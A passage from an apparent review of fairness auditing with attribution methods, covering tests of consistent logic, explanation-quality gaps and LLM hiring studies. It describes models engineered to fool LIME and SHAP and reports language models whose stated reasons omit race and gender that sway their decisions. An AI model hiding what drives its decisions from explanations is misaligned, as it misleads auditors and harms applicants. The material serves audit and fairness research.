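A network can show this combination of low attribution and unequal outcomes because it really does ignore the attribute. In an extreme example from the paper, a model that ignores age decides correctly about four older people and wrongly refuses the only young one. Its outcomes are very unequal by several measures, but an attribution of zero for age is accurate. Model A, which ignores the group, can also have unequal approval rates. Neither case is a problem for a test of consistent logic.

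Dimanov and colleagues think the altered networks in their experiments still used the attribute while hiding it, which would be a problem. The altered networks were more accurate than networks for which the researchers had held the attribute constant, so the altered ones apparently still drew information from it. Plots of the average prediction against the attribute also showed that it could still affect predictions.

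If the score changes steeply only between the attribute's two real values, local weights would not show the attribute's effect, but integrated gradients can show it if the auditor chooses the right baseline. Suppose the baseline for a woman is a man whose other features are identical to hers. Only sex changes along the line between them, so the method has to assign the entire difference in score to sex. An auditor can get the same number without any attribution method by changing the recorded sex and running the model again.

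Wang and colleagues reply that the protected attribute's attribution alone is not enough to judge a model, because proxies can carry the same information. This is a good answer for their own test, which compares complete lists and so can also detect a model like C. But they also assume that lowering an attribute's attribution reduces its real influence, which is why they adopted the same penalty as a repair. The accuracy comparison by Dimanov and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption, and the existence of proxies does not remove the doubt.

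### Models built to deceive the explainer

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates against real people but produces explanations that look harmless. LIME and SHAP both explain a single prediction by running the model on artificial variations of that person's data. LIME then fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Many of the variations look unlike any real person, so the model can treat them differently.

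The researchers started with models that decided purely by race or sex and disguised them in this way. They used data on defendants, on crime in American communities and on German borrowers. LIME then ranked a harmless feature first for all or nearly all of the cases, and SHAP did so for most of them. The disguise used against SHAP also changed between 9% and 25% of the models' decisions. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

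Someone who checked a single explanation for race would miss a disguised model's use of it. Comparing explanations between two groups is a better safeguard, provided that each person's attributions add up to their score minus a common average. If a disguised model scores every man 1 and every woman 0, each man's attributions must add up to 1 more than each woman's, whichever features they are assigned to. Comparing matched pairs would therefore reveal a difference in the attributions, although the difference would appear under the wrong feature. LIME lacks this safeguard because its attributions need not add up in the same way.

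The safeguard does not help with Ana and Ben because their attributions have the same total, so a disguise could in principle make their two lists identical. Attributions are therefore easiest to manipulate when the decisions agree, which is also when an auditor most needs them. Slack and colleagues did not test such a case, because their models' decisions were openly discriminatory.

### When attribution methods disagree

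Explanation methods can also give conflicting explanations of models that have not been manipulated. Before Dimanov and colleagues altered the networks they had trained on the Adult data, SHAP ranked sex as the most important feature for an average of 106 people, integrated gradients for 39, LIME for one and local weights for nobody. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things.

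Even SHAP and integrated gradients, which both compare a person with a baseline, can disagree when the baseline is the same. Suppose that a lender rates income and years in work from 0 to 10 and uses these formulas:

Women: score = the lower of income and years

Men: score = 1 + 0.5 × income + 0.25 × years

A woman and a man each have 6 for income and 8 for years, and both score 6. The baseline is 4 for both features, which gives a score of 4 under either formula. If the auditor explains each applicant with the formula for their own group, the attributions are:

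| | Integrated gradients: income, years | Shapley values: income, years |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Man | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Income is the lower rating all along the straight line from the baseline to the woman, so integrated gradients assigns it both points. The Shapley calculation changes one feature at a time. The first change adds nothing, because the other feature is still 4, and the second adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1 point.

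An auditor using integrated gradients would conclude that the lender judges these two applicants by different logic, while an auditor using Shapley values would conclude that it judges them by the same logic. The logic does differ, because another year in work would raise the man's score but not the woman's. Testing more pairs would help. If both applicants have 8 for income and 6 for years, the Shapley values are (1, 1) for the woman and (2, 0.5) for the man, so both methods detect the difference.

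If a model ignores the group, any explanation method that always returns the same answer for the same input gives identical applicants identical lists, so disagreement between methods is less likely to cause a false alarm. The choice of method matters more when the matches are imperfect or the model uses the group. The close agreement between methods that Wang and colleagues reported came only from logistic regression.

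### What an auditor can learn from outside

Popoola and Sheppard argue in their survey that explanations computed after training are structurally unable to certify that a model reasons fairly. They cite work by Anders and colleagues, which they describe as a proof that no axiom-based method of this kind can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. They also argue that judging from observational data whether explanations are fair requires causal assumptions.

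This is right about records of past decisions. For example, models A and C produce identical records if each applicant has equal values for income and years. But an auditor who can run the model can also test invented applicants. An applicant with 8 for income and 4 for years scores 6 under model A, while under model C the score is 8 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. Unlike a test of counterfactual fairness, this experiment requires no theory of how incomes arise.

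An auditor cannot test every combination of features, and a disguised model may behave differently when the auditor's invented applicants look unrealistic. Using real applicants' data makes the disguise harder to maintain, and access to the model's weights would let the auditor examine its calculation directly. Without that access, an auditor who finds no difference can rule one out only among the people tested.

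### Unequal explanations and unequal logic

Some researchers who write about procedural fairness instead measure whether explanations are equally good for both groups. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a medical model that relies on irrelevant facts such as the name of the hospital. The explanations reveal this for men, so doctors overrule the model when it is wrong. For women, the explanations wrongly point to symptoms, so doctors trust the model and make more mistakes. The model can use the same logic for everyone and still do more harm to women.

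Dai and colleagues compared explanation quality between groups on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset of students' results. They explained logistic regressions and neural networks with six methods, and measured four properties:

- Fidelity: the explanation identifies the features that matter to the model. The researchers used two measures of this.
- Stability: the explanation changes little when the person's data change slightly.
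- Consistency: repeating the calculation gives the same explanation.
- Sparsity: the explanation relies on few features.

Of 162 comparisons, 30 showed a significant difference between groups, while chance alone would produce about eight at a 5% threshold. Differences were most common for integrated gradients (33% of comparisons) and SHAP (30%), the two methods that most tests of consistent logic rely on.

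Not all of these differences are errors. One measure of fidelity compares the five features with the highest attributions with the five largest weights in a logistic regression. Only SHAP and integrated gradients showed a significant gap between groups on this measure, both on German Credit. But someone with an average income gets an attribution of zero for income, however large its weight, so the gap could arise because the groups differ in their features. Dai and colleagues say that a gap in sparsity may also reflect the model's true behaviour, for instance if it relies on more features for one group. An auditor checking for consistent logic would want to find such a gap, and correcting the explanations to remove it would hide evidence of inconsistency.

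Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability*, compare the quality of the two groups' explanations rather than the explanations themselves. They measure quality by removing each person's most important feature and checking whether the prediction gets worse. One of their two measures compares how often members of each group have a high-quality explanation, and the other compares the average quality of the best explanations in each group. They considered comparing the explanations directly but decided against it. They call the link between bias and the distance between explanations controversial, because explanations naturally vary and judging which differences are unfair requires expert knowledge.

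This avoids the need for a similarity measure, but an explanation can count as bad only because the person's score is well above the cutoff. Suppose model A approves two people who would both repay, one rated 6 for both income and years and the other rated 8 for both. Removing a feature means replacing it with the average, 5. The first person's score falls from 6 to 5.5, so the model now wrongly refuses the loan, and the explanation counts as good. The second person's score falls from 8 to 6.5, so the model still approves the loan, and the explanation counts as bad, even though both lists of attributions are exactly right. If one group has higher ratings than the other, model A will appear to give it worse explanations.

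In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) measure how much the stability of explanations differs between groups. For each person, they average the SHAP and LIME attributions, then add random noise to the person's features, replace some features with a baseline value and compute the attributions again. If the attributions change by a total of Δ on average, the person's stability is 1/(1 + Δ). The Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity (GESD) for two groups is the difference between their average stabilities.

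Model C shows why equal stability does not imply equal logic. It scores one group by income and the other by years. If both features receive the same amount of noise and the auditor explains each group with its own formula, the attributions in both groups change by the same amount on average, so the groups have equal stability.

Conversely, a consistent model can have explanations that are more stable for one group than for another. For example, a score might rise with income up to $45,000 and stay flat above that. Slight changes in income then affect the attributions of people below this level but not those of people well above it. If one group earns less, its explanations will be less stable, even though the model applies the same formula to everyone.

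The experimental results fit this account. On four datasets, the reweighing method, which used logistic regression, had the lowest or joint lowest GESD, between 0.002 and 0.01. An adversarially trained neural network had values between 0.02 and 0.07. Popoola and Sheppard attribute higher values in their own network to its more complex decisions. A logistic regression applies the same weights to everybody, so noise affects both groups similarly. This would be true even if the regression gave one group a large bonus, as model B does.

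### Errors that create or hide a difference

Unequal explanation quality matters to a test of consistent logic because the test does not separate errors in the explanations from differences in the model. Suppose an auditor of model A compares only people with 6 for both income and years. The correct attributions are (0.5, 0.5) for everyone. The explainer is accurate for group 0, but in group 1 it shifts 0.3 from one feature to the other, giving half the people (0.8, 0.2) and the other half (0.2, 0.8).

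The attributions for any two people from different groups now differ by a total of 0.6, although the model treats both people identically. The errors cancel in the average attributions but not in the average distance, because distances cannot be negative. The model could also fail the test by Wang and colleagues, because the attributions are more spread out in group 1.

Comparing people within the same group helps only if the auditor does so in both groups. Pairs within group 0 do not differ, so comparing only these pairs with the mixed pairs would seem to confirm that the model is inconsistent. Within group 1, half the pairs agree and half differ by 1.2. The average difference is therefore 0.6, the same as for mixed pairs, which suggests that the explainer is at fault.

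An explainer can also hide a real difference between groups. Suppose an auditor explains model C with a network like FastSHAP, which learns to estimate attributions, and nearly all of the network's training examples come from group 0. The correct attributions are (0.75, 0.25) in group 0 and (0.25, 0.75) in group 1, but the network might return (0.75, 0.25) for both. Checking that the attributions add up to the score would not expose the mistake, because both pairs have the same total.

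An auditor could check for such errors by running the explainer on two artificial models with known formulas, using the same applicants. One model would ignore group membership, so any difference in the explanations for identical applicants would come from the explainer. The other would deliberately treat the groups differently, to test whether the explainer detects the difference. Good results would not guarantee that the explainer is accurate on a complicated network. Dai and colleagues found that explanations were generally less faithful for neural networks than for logistic regression, and most of the significant gaps on their more widely applicable measure of fidelity involved neural networks.

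### Bias in the system and inequality in society

Even an accurate explanation does not show why a feature has the effect it does. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, distinguish bias that a system produces from inequality that it accurately reflects. They take the distinction from the mathematician Paola Lopez, who applied it to an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service.

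The algorithm predicted people's chances of finding work and lowered the prediction for women, people with care responsibilities and citizens of non-European countries. If women do have lower chances, Lopez calls this societal bias, meaning that the data accurately describe an unjust reality. The algorithm also recorded only two genders, although Austrian law recognises more. Lopez counts this as socio-technical bias because inequality has distorted the data themselves. Fahimi and colleagues argue that the provider can fix socio-technical bias within the system, whereas societal bias calls for political action or redistribution. They acknowledge that the two are not always easy to separate.

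SHAP could give being female a negative attribution whether the data were accurate or distorted. An auditor would need independent evidence about the labour market to tell which. A test of consistent logic that left sex out of its similarity measure would count the deduction as inconsistent in either case, because the algorithm gives a woman a lower chance than a man with the same record.

The harm also depends on how officials use the prediction. The service offered support only to people with a medium chance of finding work, between 25% and 66%. A deduction that lowered a woman's chance from 26% to 24% would make her ineligible for support, while one from 67% to 65% would make her eligible. Whether the service should help the people with the lowest chances can't be determined from the attribution or the accuracy of the data.

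### Language models that screen applicants

A language model can state reasons for its decisions, so an auditor might hope to use those instead of attributions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this in hiring. They changed the names on 111 real résumés from the information technology sector to suggest a Black or white, female or male candidate. Models then decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview. The rest of each résumé stayed the same, so its versions were almost perfectly matched.

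Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. These worked with simple prompts, where the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points in four models with downloadable weights. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, taken from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap rose to 11 points in Mistral Small, one of the four models, and to between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

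The gaps reached about 12 points across the settings. Whenever they appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. They were about as large after the researchers removed phrases that might have explained this direction, such as the mention of people from all backgrounds in Meta's description of its culture.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the difference in treatment. Karvonen and Marks examined justifications by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in settings with significant race or gender gaps. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of either attribute. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering, in a setting where Black and female candidates had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. The decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender for 63 résumés, and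 the model's reasoning mentioned neither in any of these cases.

If a model accepts one version of a résumé and rejects another, a test of consistent logic could compare its justifications for the two decisions. The model presumably judges the same qualifications differently, perhaps by calling four years of experience solid in one case and insufficient in the other. The comparison might therefore reveal inconsistent standards even if neither justification mentions race. The study searched for references to race and gender but did not measure such differences. A rejected candidate who saw only one justification could not notice the inconsistency.

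Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. When the prompt included the details about Meta, the gap in the commercial models disappeared if they had to reason in writing before answering. It returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So an auditor who asks a model to explain its decision may be testing a different procedure from the one the employer uses.

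### Changing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also examined what happens inside the models with downloadable weights. As such a model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they then replaced each activation v with

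v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u,

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups' average positions are 2 and 6, for example, the edit moves every activation to 4 along that direction and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. It had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

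This is stronger evidence about a model's logic than an explanation alone, because the researchers changed part of the calculation and observed how decisions changed. The directions came from invented scenarios in an earlier study, so they were not tailored to the résumés. They also worked when the résumés contained no names and suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit for race and gender removed much of this gap, which suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

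A related method has been less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan used it to reduce racial bias in two smaller models by about half, but their results did not carry over well to differently worded prompts.

The study does not directly compare stated reasons with internal activity. The researchers analysed the written reasons of commercial models, whose activations they could not edit, and edited the activations of other models. The study also leaves open what would happen with loans, or with the detailed job descriptions that real employers use. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in the models employers use in late 2026.
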